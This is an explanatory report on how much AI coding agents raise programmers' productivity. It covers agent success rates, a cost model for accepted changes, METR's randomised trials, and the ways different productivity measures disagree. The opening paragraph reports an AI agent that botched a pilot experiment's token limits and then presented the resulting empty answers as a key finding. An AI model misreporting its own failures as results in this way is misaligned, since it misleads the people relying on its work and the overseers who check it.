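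One of the failures came from a task close to AI research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. An automated test that only checked whether the experiment ran would have missed the mistake.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of those two newer models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for employees. The standard is strict, and a draft that meets two thirds of the criteria may still save someone time. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The scores therefore leave out some work that agents already finish.

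Freelance work shows a similar gap, but it is shrinking quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a benchmark of paid projects, including architecture, video and web apps, in which human judges compare an agent's work with a professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out and on 15.8% by the summer of 2026. The later score is from Fable 5, which scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the difference between Fable 5's two scores must come from the kind of work, since many of the freelance projects involve little programming.

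### What an accepted change costs

A low success rate doesn't necessarily make an agent a bad purchase. Suppose an engineer describes a task to an agent, pays for one attempt and checks the result. If the result isn't good enough, the engineer repairs it or starts again by hand. The expected cost of an accepted change is

$$C = a + c + (1 - p) \times r$$

where $a$ is the price of the attempt, $c$ is the cost of the engineer's time for instructing the agent and checking its work, $p$ is the chance that the result is acceptable, and $r$ is the cost of putting things right when it isn't.

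The table applies this to three invented tasks, with the engineer's time at $100 an hour. The $27 attempt costs about as much as Fable 5.2's average on Artificial Analysis's tests, and the $2 attempt costs about as much as a Ruby on Rails run.

| | Obscure bug | Ordinary feature | Small change to payment code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without an agent | $1,600 | $400 | $75 |
| Price of one attempt | $27 | $5 | $2 |
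| Instructing and checking | $100 | $100 | $75 |
| Success rate | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Cost of putting a failure right | $1,600 | $200 | $75 |
| Expected cost with the agent | $1,407 | $185 | $84.50 |

The agent fails on the obscure bug four times out of five but is still worth using, because a success saves two days of work, while specifying the task and confirming the fix takes an hour. An attempt costs $127 and a success saves $1,600, so the agent would break even at a success rate of only 8%. It loses money on the payment code, despite succeeding nine times out of ten, because the engineer has to read the change so carefully that writing it would take no longer. Even a perfect success rate wouldn't make the agent worth using there.

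Errors that the engineer misses can further raise the cost of using an agent. If one in fifty accepted changes contains an error that costs $5,000 to fix, each accepted change costs an extra $100 on average, which is more than the cost of making the payment change by hand.

A second attempt is worth buying only if the first failed partly by chance. In Kryukov and Petrov's tests, Fable 5.1 failed five of 63 runs, including every run of one task. If each task had three runs, as the totals suggest, that task accounted for three of the five failures. A customer who kept retrying it would probably have paid for more failed runs.

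The AI company earns the most per attempt from the obscure bug, and four fifths of that revenue comes from failed attempts. The customer is still right to keep buying. Customers can therefore make repeat purchases even when success rates are quite low, as long as the successes are valuable and the failures are easy to spot.

Token prices matter little in the example. For the ordinary feature, the attempt costs $5 of the $185, and nearly all the rest is the engineer's time. Price matters more when a cheaper model would do the job equally well. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

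### How experienced developers supervise agents

The hour of instructing and checking in the example is a guess, but experienced developers do supervise agents closely. Between August and October 2025, Huang and colleagues watched 13 of them work for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. Many of the 13 were using Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5. Nine, all working in areas they knew well, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working in less familiar areas, didn't always read the code but monitored the agent's decisions and what the program did. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing software fitted together.

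The developers also kept the jobs small, with a median of 1.8 steps per instruction. Two people with plans of 70 steps or more never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Survey respondents said they had to change the agent's code about half the time. Thirty-three of them mentioned simple tasks as suitable for agents and one as unsuitable, while three mentioned complex tasks as suitable and 16 as unsuitable. None said agents could replace human decisions.

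Huang and colleagues recruited the survey respondents through AI projects on GitHub, so the respondents probably liked agents more than most people do. Agents have also improved since then, and the researchers expect line-by-line review to become less necessary. But Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026) that developers working on large companies' production software usually gave agents only small, well-defined tasks. One participant described tasks that took an agent a minute at most.

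Supervision limits how much finished work a customer can get by buying more attempts. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) includes this limit in a simulation of software teams, where each supervised agent uses some of the developers' monitoring capacity. In the ordinary feature example, the engineer spends an hour on each attempt and two more hours on each of the 40% that fail, an average of 1.8 hours per feature. At that rate, the engineer can finish between four and five features in an eight-hour day, compared with two by hand. Running twice as many agents doubles the company's bill, but the engineer can't accept more features until checking and repairs take less time.

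## What have randomised trials found about speed?

In the invented example of the ordinary feature, an agent more than doubles an engineer's output. It is hard to check whether real engineers gain this much, because people who use agents differ from people who don't, and most people save agents for the tasks that suit them. A randomised trial avoids both problems by choosing at random which people or tasks get AI. If the trial is large enough, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

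### METR's early-2025 trial

The best-known trial found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour between February and June 2025 to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code.

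Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests, each meant to take two hours at most, and estimated how long they would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes requested by reviewers. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin toss, splitting the work into more pieces or writing longer code with AI couldn't make them look more productive.

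The developers worked on 246 tasks, and the ones with AI allowed took 19% longer. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own estimates, and the researchers adjusted for this. They defined the change in time, $S$, as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

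The task speedup is then $1/(1+S)$. A change of +19% means a task speedup of about 0.84, so the developers worked at 84% of their usual pace.

Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine learning experts, whom METR offered money for accurate predictions, expected cuts of 39% and 38%. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They misjudged AI's effect even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their estimates and the actual times.

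### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

The researchers considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that they needed little help, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as that an odd-looking line of code was needed to handle old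 data. The sample was too small to test each explanation properly, and the researchers call this part of their analysis speculative.

Domenic Denicola, who maintains a web browser engine called jsdom, completed 19 of the trial's tasks and later said that getting the agent to do everything could feel like a game. This made repetitive work more fun, but Denicola doubted that it was faster. The agent didn't follow the project's style, got stuck on simple errors and kept using an outdated convention for a web standard. Without AI, Denicola wrote code without distractions. Denicola worked on one task at a time and later thought that running many agents in parallel would be more promising, but tools designed for that, such as Codex, had not come out at the time of the trial.

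Weak models and inexperience with Cursor look less likely to explain the slowdown. The developers mostly used the best models of the time, and those who already knew Cursor were slowed by a similar amount. It is less clear whether developers did more on each task when they had AI. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of estimated work, so some of the extra time might have gone into extra features or tests. But the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others.

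Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The trial is good evidence that the tools of early 2025 didn't make experts much faster on code they knew well, and weaker evidence that the tools made them slower. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply to most programmers and is compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

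### The late-2025 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval | Task speedup |
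|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned against reading this as a finding that AI now made developers 18% faster, as some readers did. Both later intervals include zero, and the 18% comes from only ten people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, say the data are an unreliable measure of how much AI helps. They still think developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, based partly on conversations with participants.

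### Which way the problems bias the result

The main problem was that a growing share of developers told METR they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. If these developers save more time with AI than the ones who stayed in the trial, the trial understates the average time saving.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Holding back such tasks also makes the measured time saving too small, if developers can tell where AI helps most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

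METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse because developers gave up less by refusing. The cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because some of the additional refusals may have come from lower pay rather than better tools.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If they tended to abandon the longest tasks, the measured average time without AI is too low, so the measured saving is again too small.

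Running several agents at once could bias the result in either direction. Suppose a developer works on two AI tasks side by side for an hour. Reporting an hour for each task would count the same hour twice and hide some of the saving. If the developer instead reported only the minutes spent writing prompts, that would leave out the effort of switching between tasks and make AI look faster than it is. Differences in quality could also bias the result either way, since developers told METR that the code, tests or documentation they produced sometimes differed depending on whether they had used AI.

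METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true gain. That conclusion depends on developers being at least partly right about where AI helps, and in the first trial they were badly wrong about its average effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to compare developers' predictions with the time AI saved. AI cut the time taken by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on other tasks. Developers therefore seem to have some ability to predict where AI helps, although TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no confidence intervals.

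TFD also estimated a 25% cut in task time for the developer who gained the most. It reached a rough overall figure of 20%, which would be a task speedup of 1.25, by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and that the missing ones were like the biggest gainers in it.

The true saving could be higher still, because the missing tasks may differ from those in the data. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 6%, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The trial would measure a saving of 6% if the developer withheld the long task, but if all ten were submitted, it would show AI cutting the total from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 50%. But the developer might never have spent 20 hours on the long task without AI, in which case AI did not really save 18 hours.

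### Earlier trials of autocomplete

Trials of older tools had found clearer gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues report a trial from May and June 2022 that asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The trial randomly assigned some of them to use GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool. Everyone could see the 12 tests their program had to pass, and faster programmers earned more. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. The Copilot group thus took 55.8% less time, with an interval from 21% to 89%, and was about 2.3 times as fast. Unlike METR's developers, these programmers underestimated the gain, guessing 35% on average.

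*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the largest trials, which covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between 2022 and 2023, each company gave a randomly chosen group of developers access to Copilot before the others. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%).

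That estimate applies to people who took up the tool when their employer offered it. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, so simply comparing developers with and without access would have averaged the effect of Copilot over many who weren't using it. Cui and colleagues used the random offer to isolate the effect on those who signed up because of it. They also found that less experienced developers gained more.

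*Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (Thomas, 2026) describes two smaller trials with less certain results. In 2024, Google gave 96 of its developers a set task, which took 96 minutes on average with AI features and 114 without. This is usually summarised as a 21% speedup, though Google's researchers said their confidence interval was large. Another software company followed 106 developers for three weeks and found no change in their measured output, although 84% reported positive changes in their daily work.

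### Trials from 2026

These early results provide little evidence about agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers (2026)* noted in May that most research on AI and programming had studied autocomplete or chatbots. Trials of newer agents are scarce, and the most relevant ones either concern other kinds of work or have no results yet.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) is the closest to a trial of agents in research. Starting in March 2026, the company gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents. Over the next six months, this group began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but produced no more papers. A paper can easily take longer than six months, so more papers may follow. But the extra projects could also be ones the researchers would previously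 have had good reason not to start.

The trial also shows how a comparison without random assignment can mislead. It found no increase in papers when access to agents was assigned at random, yet social scientists who had already chosen to use agents produced more research than those who hadn't. Agents may increase output for people skilled enough to adopt them early, but productive researchers may also be quicker to try new tools.

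About 35% of the control group used AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of the group given Claude Code. The gaps for data cleaning and robustness checks were about ten percentage points. Because AI use differed only modestly between the groups, the trial probably understates the effect of using an agent heavily.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports another trial, in which 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. According to clawdbytes (2026), the two groups took about the same time, with no statistically significant difference, and the AI group scored 17% lower on a test of how well they understood the code. The earlier trials suggested that developers in this situation would gain a lot of speed. With only 52 people, this trial could have missed a moderate gain.

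In August 2026, a much larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), randomised 6,806 employees of an IT company in India. For one day, they had no AI, a version of Copilot limited to Anthropic's small Haiku model, or a version that also included the stronger Sonnet and Opus models. They worked on 14 programming tasks in two blocks of three and a half hours, and hidden tests graded their code. The registration contains no results. The score will measure how much people finished in a fixed time, not how long each task took. The researchers removed every task that the strongest model solved at the first attempt, which excludes some of the work where agents would help most.

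### Why the results differ

| Trial | AI tool | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Autocomplete | One small web server | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | Autocomplete | Normal work at three companies | 26% more pull requests |
| METR, early 2025 | Cursor, including its agent | Developers' own tasks in mature projects | 19% more time |
| METR, late 2025 | Newer tools, including agents | Developers' own tasks in varied projects | 4% to 18% less time |
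| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Code | Social science research | 14% more projects started, no more papers |

Better tools can't explain the whole pattern, because the weakest tool produced the largest gain. The web server was a small, self-contained task with a visible standard for success, and Copilot's model had probably been trained on many similar programs. METR's developers were changing huge programs that they understood better than any AI did. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before, which fits this explanation.

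Experience also matters, but the trials can't separate its effect from that of the task. Peng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both found larger gains for less experienced programmers, while METR studied experts doing expert work. No trial has had the same people both write the web server and change a million-line project, with and without AI.

The outcomes aren't equivalent either. METR measured time on tasks that developers had defined in advance, whereas a company that counts pull requests may see an increase because people split their work into smaller pieces. Gains can also shrink between one stage of work and the next, as they did for the social scientists. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) similarly found that higher coding productivity at 718 companies did not fully carry through to software output.

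Research staff at AI companies know their own systems well, like the developers in METR's trial, but they also write many short programs for new experiments, which is more like the web server task. The trials therefore suggest that speedups probably vary widely between tasks within a single researcher's week. None of the trials measured a current agent on AI research work.

### Is refusing to work without AI evidence that it helps?

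The more people rely on AI, the harder it is to find a fair comparison group. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early in 2023 because developers in the control group wanted access. By late 2025, METR was losing the developers who expected the most from AI from its trial. The Indian company avoided this problem by removing its employees' AI tools without warning, but few employers would do that for more than a day.

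Bowley interprets METR's difficulties as a sign that developers have come to depend on AI. Refusal is certainly a form of revealed preference, since the developers turned down money. How large a benefit would justify turning it down? Suppose a developer values an hour at $100 and has two tasks that each take two hours with AI. METR will pay $50 an hour for both, but the developer must do one of them without AI, which takes $t$ hours. Taking part costs the developer $t - 2$ extra hours, so refusing makes financial sense only if

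$$100(t - 2) > 50(t + 2)$$

which means that $t$ is more than six hours. On these assumptions, a developer who cared only about time and money would refuse only if AI made the work more than three times as fast. At the first trial's rate of $150 an hour, which is more than the developer's time is worth, no speedup would be large enough to justify refusing.

Some developers may gain that much, and the one who mentioned 20-hour tasks evidently believed so. But people can also refuse because working by hand has become unpleasant. One told METR "my head's going to explode" if they do too much by hand, and compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A developer who feels this way might refuse even if AI saved no time.

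In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and Becker and colleagues report that many kept using Cursor. Some said that AI made the work less tiring. That is a real benefit and a good reason for an employer to keep paying, so neither a developer's preference for AI nor a renewed subscription shows that anyone is working faster.

Dependence on AI can also make its benefit look larger than it is. If developers lose practice or know their own code less well, they will be slower without AI than they used to be. Taking AI away would then slow them down a lot, even if they produced no more with it than before they adopted it. Anthropic's finding that AI users understood their code less well makes this plausible, although it came from people learning a new library and not from experienced developers.

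Refusals are therefore strong evidence that developers value AI but only moderate evidence that it makes them faster. METR has suggested running shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. Offering different rates would show how much each developer would have to be paid to give up AI for a week, which is more informative than a refusal at $50 an hour. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from withholding the tasks they most want to do with AI, but it would bring back the artificial conditions of the web server trial.

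## Why do measures of programmers' productivity disagree?

The randomised trials measured different outcomes, from time per task to the number of papers, and this variety is typical. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes, such as satisfaction or stress. A typical study used five measures.

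Measures with the same name can also differ. To measure task time, some researchers used a clock, while others asked developers to estimate a percentage or rate their speed on a scale. Wittig and colleagues could usually compare such results only by direction (faster or slower), not size. Some survey questions don't even establish the direction. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or become slower.

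The results also varied with the kind of measure. In studies explicitly about productivity, 71% of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective records. Some papers contributed several results, and the two sets of results may have covered different tools and people, so the gap doesn't show how inaccurate the perceptions are. Twelve of these 27 studies didn't discuss any other factors that might have affected their findings, such as experience or task difficulty.

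### Lines of code

Managers have counted lines of code for decades because it is easy. The count penalises programmers who use languages that need fewer lines, and it encourages padding. According to *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), it stayed in use because a program's length was a fair guide to the effort of writing it. Agents weaken that connection because a programmer can now add a thousand lines with very little effort.

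More lines can also mean worse code. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones. The program is now easier to maintain, but the line count falls by 1,800. Agents seem to add unnecessary lines instead. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that code in agents' pull requests was 1.87 times as redundant as code in people's. The eightfold increase in code from which Kwa estimates researcher uplift at Anthropic therefore need not mean eight times as much working software.

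At one organisation described in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), AI-generated code rose from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, 45 times the earlier rate. Some of this code presumably replaced code that people would have written. An employee said the lines couldn't be converted into money, and treated a sudden rise only as a reason to look more closely. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that the most striking industry claims, such as AI writing most of a company's code, also describe how much code is produced rather than how much it is worth.

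### Pull requests

A merged pull request is closer to a finished piece of work, but it can contain anything from a corrected typo to a new payment system. Programmers can also split their work into more pull requests, and as Third Bit notes, they have a reason to do so once they know someone is counting. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

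In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers an official target of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that active developers there opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. They don't seem to have done it by splitting their work, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated reviewers took over, so a merge became weaker evidence that another programmer had found the code acceptable. According to the paper, its checks are evidence against gaming but don't show what the added code was worth.

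Even when researchers agree on how to count output, they can't easily tell how much of the increase came from AI. He et al. compared AI users with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 at the levels of use seen in April 2026. Another of their methods gave an average gain of only about 14%, though they think it understates a benefit that grows with use.

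In public projects, a merge may not involve a second person. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, checked 2,019 pull requests by people who used Claude Code. The programmers had merged 95% of these requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. These merges mostly show that the programmer considered the work done.

Hua used merged pull requests to test whether users finish more work with a better model. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Among 297 of these users, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua concludes that the higher benchmark score did not lead to more finished work.

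The merge rate had little room to rise, because these developers already merged more than 90% of their pull requests. Fable 5 might have saved them time or improved their code without changing the rate. The number of merges per week has no such limit, but it didn't clearly rise either. After six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. The newer models therefore probably didn't increase the number of merges much, although the code in each merge may have become more valuable.

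### Tokens

Employers who set token targets treat token use, which AI companies bill for, as a measure of their engineers' productivity. Agarwal and colleagues tested this measure at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, by comparing the token use of 404 engineers over five weeks in the summer of 2026 with the number of commits (saved sets of changes) each engineer made.

Engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. Commits are an imprecise measure of output, which can hide a real connection between output and token use. But even after the researchers adjusted for this, engineers used only about 40% more tokens in weeks when their output was twice the usual.

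Up to two fifths of token use did not vary with commits. Some of it may have been waste, and some may have come from JetBrains testing its own AI products. Engineers also told the company that they used agents to analyse data, research topics and plan their work, which may be valuable without producing a commit. A growing token bill is therefore good evidence that engineers are using agents more, but it doesn't reliably show how much more they produce.

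### Time per task

Timing a task avoids the problem of counting pieces of work that differ in size, especially if someone defines the task in advance. But the result applies only to the tasks chosen for timing, and it doesn't reflect differences in quality unless someone checks the finished work.

Some developers in METR's late-2025 trial said they switched to tasks that suited AI when they had agents. METR (2026) warned that differences in time might therefore not correspond to differences in value.

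Without AI, a hypothetical engineer spends all 40 hours of the work week on core work and produces one unit of value per hour. With AI, the engineer spends 30 hours on core work, at 1.25 times the old speed, and 10 hours building data dashboards, at 10 times the old speed. Dashboard work that would have taken an hour by hand is worth only 0.15 units.

| | Hours worked | Speed | Hours the work would take by hand | Value of each hour by hand | Total value |
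|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI: core work | 40 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| With AI: core work | 30 | 1.25 | 37.5 | 1 | 37.5 |
| With AI: dashboards | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.15 | 15 |
| With AI: whole week | 40 | | 137.5 | | 52.5 |

The engineer now does work that would have taken 137.5 hours by hand, and can truthfully report working 3.4 times as fast. But the week's work is worth only 1.3 times as much, 52.5 units instead of 40.

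The dashboards are still a sensible choice. An hour spent on them now produces 1.5 units, compared with 1.25 for core work. Before AI, the same hour would have produced 0.15 units, which is why the engineer built none. But the dashboards account for almost three quarters of the 137.5 hours and add very little to the 50 units that 40 hours of core work with AI would have produced.

### Old tasks or new tasks

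Economists face the same difficulty, which they call the index number problem, when they measure the cost of living. If computers become much cheaper and people buy many more of them, the measured saving depends on whether economists price what people bought before the change or what they bought after it.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, apply the idea to AI. For each task $j$, let $t^0_j$ be the time it takes without AI and $t^1_j$ the time it takes with AI. Let $x^0_j$ be how much of the task a person did before AI, and $x^1_j$ how much they do now. The two possible speedups are

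$$\text{old tasks: } \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad\qquad \text{new tasks: } \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

The core work in the engineer's old week took 40 hours and would now take 32, a speedup of 1.25. The tasks in the new week take 40 hours and would have taken 137.5 before, a speedup of 3.4. The value of the engineer's work rose by a factor of 1.3, which is between the two speedups but much closer to the one for the old tasks.

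Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the gain in value always lies in this range if people divide their time to produce the most value and doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. Even then, the speedup on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any factor. If AI made dashboards 20 times as fast instead of 10, and the dashboards a person could make by hand in an hour were worth half as much, the week would still produce 52.5 units, but the speedup on new tasks would rise from 3.4 to 5.9.

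One of the two researchers began building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working app at the first attempt. Each app would previously have taken months, so the apparent speedup was enormous. But the researcher had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth months of work.

The range also depends on people knowing how much AI helps them. Suppose the engineer overrates the dashboards, and those that would take an hour to build by hand are really worth only 0.05 units. The week then produces 42.5 units, a gain of 1.06 times, which is below the speedup on old tasks. The engineer would have done better to skip the dashboards. Such mistakes are plausible, since developers in METR's first trial thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

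Even an estimate based on the old mix of tasks can be too high. Anthropic's researchers Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by around 17%. They assumed that people used it for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for that work by 80%. METR objected that the 80% came from the particular requests people had brought to Claude. A translator might translate one paragraph five times as fast with Claude without becoming five times as fast at the whole job.

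Records of how people spent their time before and after they had AI would help researchers estimate the overall gain in productivity. Cunningham (2025) explains that researchers can use both sets of records to work out how readily people replace one kind of work with another, and estimate the gain from that. With only the records from before AI, the estimate tends to be too low if the tasks can replace each other and too high if they depend on each other.

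### Surveys

In a survey, researchers can ask programmers about value directly, which they can't do by timing work or counting output. But Third Bit warns that people may think a new tool is faster simply because it is new, or give the answer they think their managers want.

Survey results for the same tool can also differ depending on the question. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot. Although 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, about 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied while saving only 30 minutes a week, and more than 100 who saved over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of time saved, perhaps because some engineers valued Copilot for making their work easier.

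Developers' survey answers can also differ from records of their work. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) combined interviews and surveys with two years of records from 703 code repositories at NAV IT, a Norwegian public-sector organisation. Developers felt more productive with AI, but their recorded activity did not rise significantly. Either they were mistaken or the benefits didn't show up as more commits and lines of code.

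Technical staff at JetBrains reported that coding agents had saved them a median of 10 hours in the previous week. But when Agarwal and colleagues asked what kind of value the work had created, 59% of the answers included "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". These answers could both be correct, because an agent can save someone 10 hours on an experiment that produces nothing useful.

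### METR's survey of value and speed

METR designed its 2026 survey to separate speed from value. The 349 respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. To measure value, METR asked them how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, all without AI, an employer would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

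In answer to these three questions, people reported median gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed. The first and third questions should have given roughly the same answer, because someone who needs two months to do a month's work should produce half as much in one month. But METR found a meaningful discrepancy, so people seem to have trouble imagining their work without AI, even when the question is precise.

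The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the response rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People who answer a long survey about AI may have unusual views on it or have thought about it more than most. METR paid about 70% of respondents, which may have attracted some people less interested in the subject.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They probably knew about the earlier trial in which developers misjudged AI's effect, and METR tentatively thinks this knowledge made their answers more accurate. They may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

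Seven people answered 10 times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't match its impression of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing a lot of useful work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

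METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger. It had expected cases like an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website 30 times as fast as by hand. If the rest of the week is unchanged, the apparent speedup is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

even if the website hardly matters. Perhaps few respondents spend their time this way. But they may also have been thinking partly about speed when they answered the questions about value, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

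In answer to one of the value questions, respondents also estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times by March 2027. METR has suggested asking the same people again in 2027 to see whether their reports match their forecasts. It also recommends that AI companies ask managers about the value of their employees' work, since managers may judge it more objectively.

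### AI estimates of the time saved

Nobody can observe how long a finished task would have taken without AI. Anthropic introduced a method in which a model estimates that time from a record of the work. The researcher then divides the estimate by the time the person actually spent. This is much cheaper than a trial, and nobody has to work without AI.

METR applied the method to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. One model condensed each transcript. Another, GPT-5, identified the work that had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for it. METR instructed GPT-5 to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. METR estimated the time people had spent by counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. If someone typed in several sessions during the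 same period, METR counted that period only once.

On the tasks they did with Claude Code, the seven people worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The person with the largest speedup ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running several agents may explain some of the difference, although the extra tasks this allowed may have been less valuable.

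METR treats these factors as a rough upper limit on each person's productivity gain. It had only 34 human estimates to compare with GPT-5's, which were typically within a factor of two or three and usually too high. When several staff members estimated their own time savings, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts. The ten-minute periods may exaggerate the saving further, because someone who types one message and then reads the agent's code for half an hour could count as having worked for only ten minutes.

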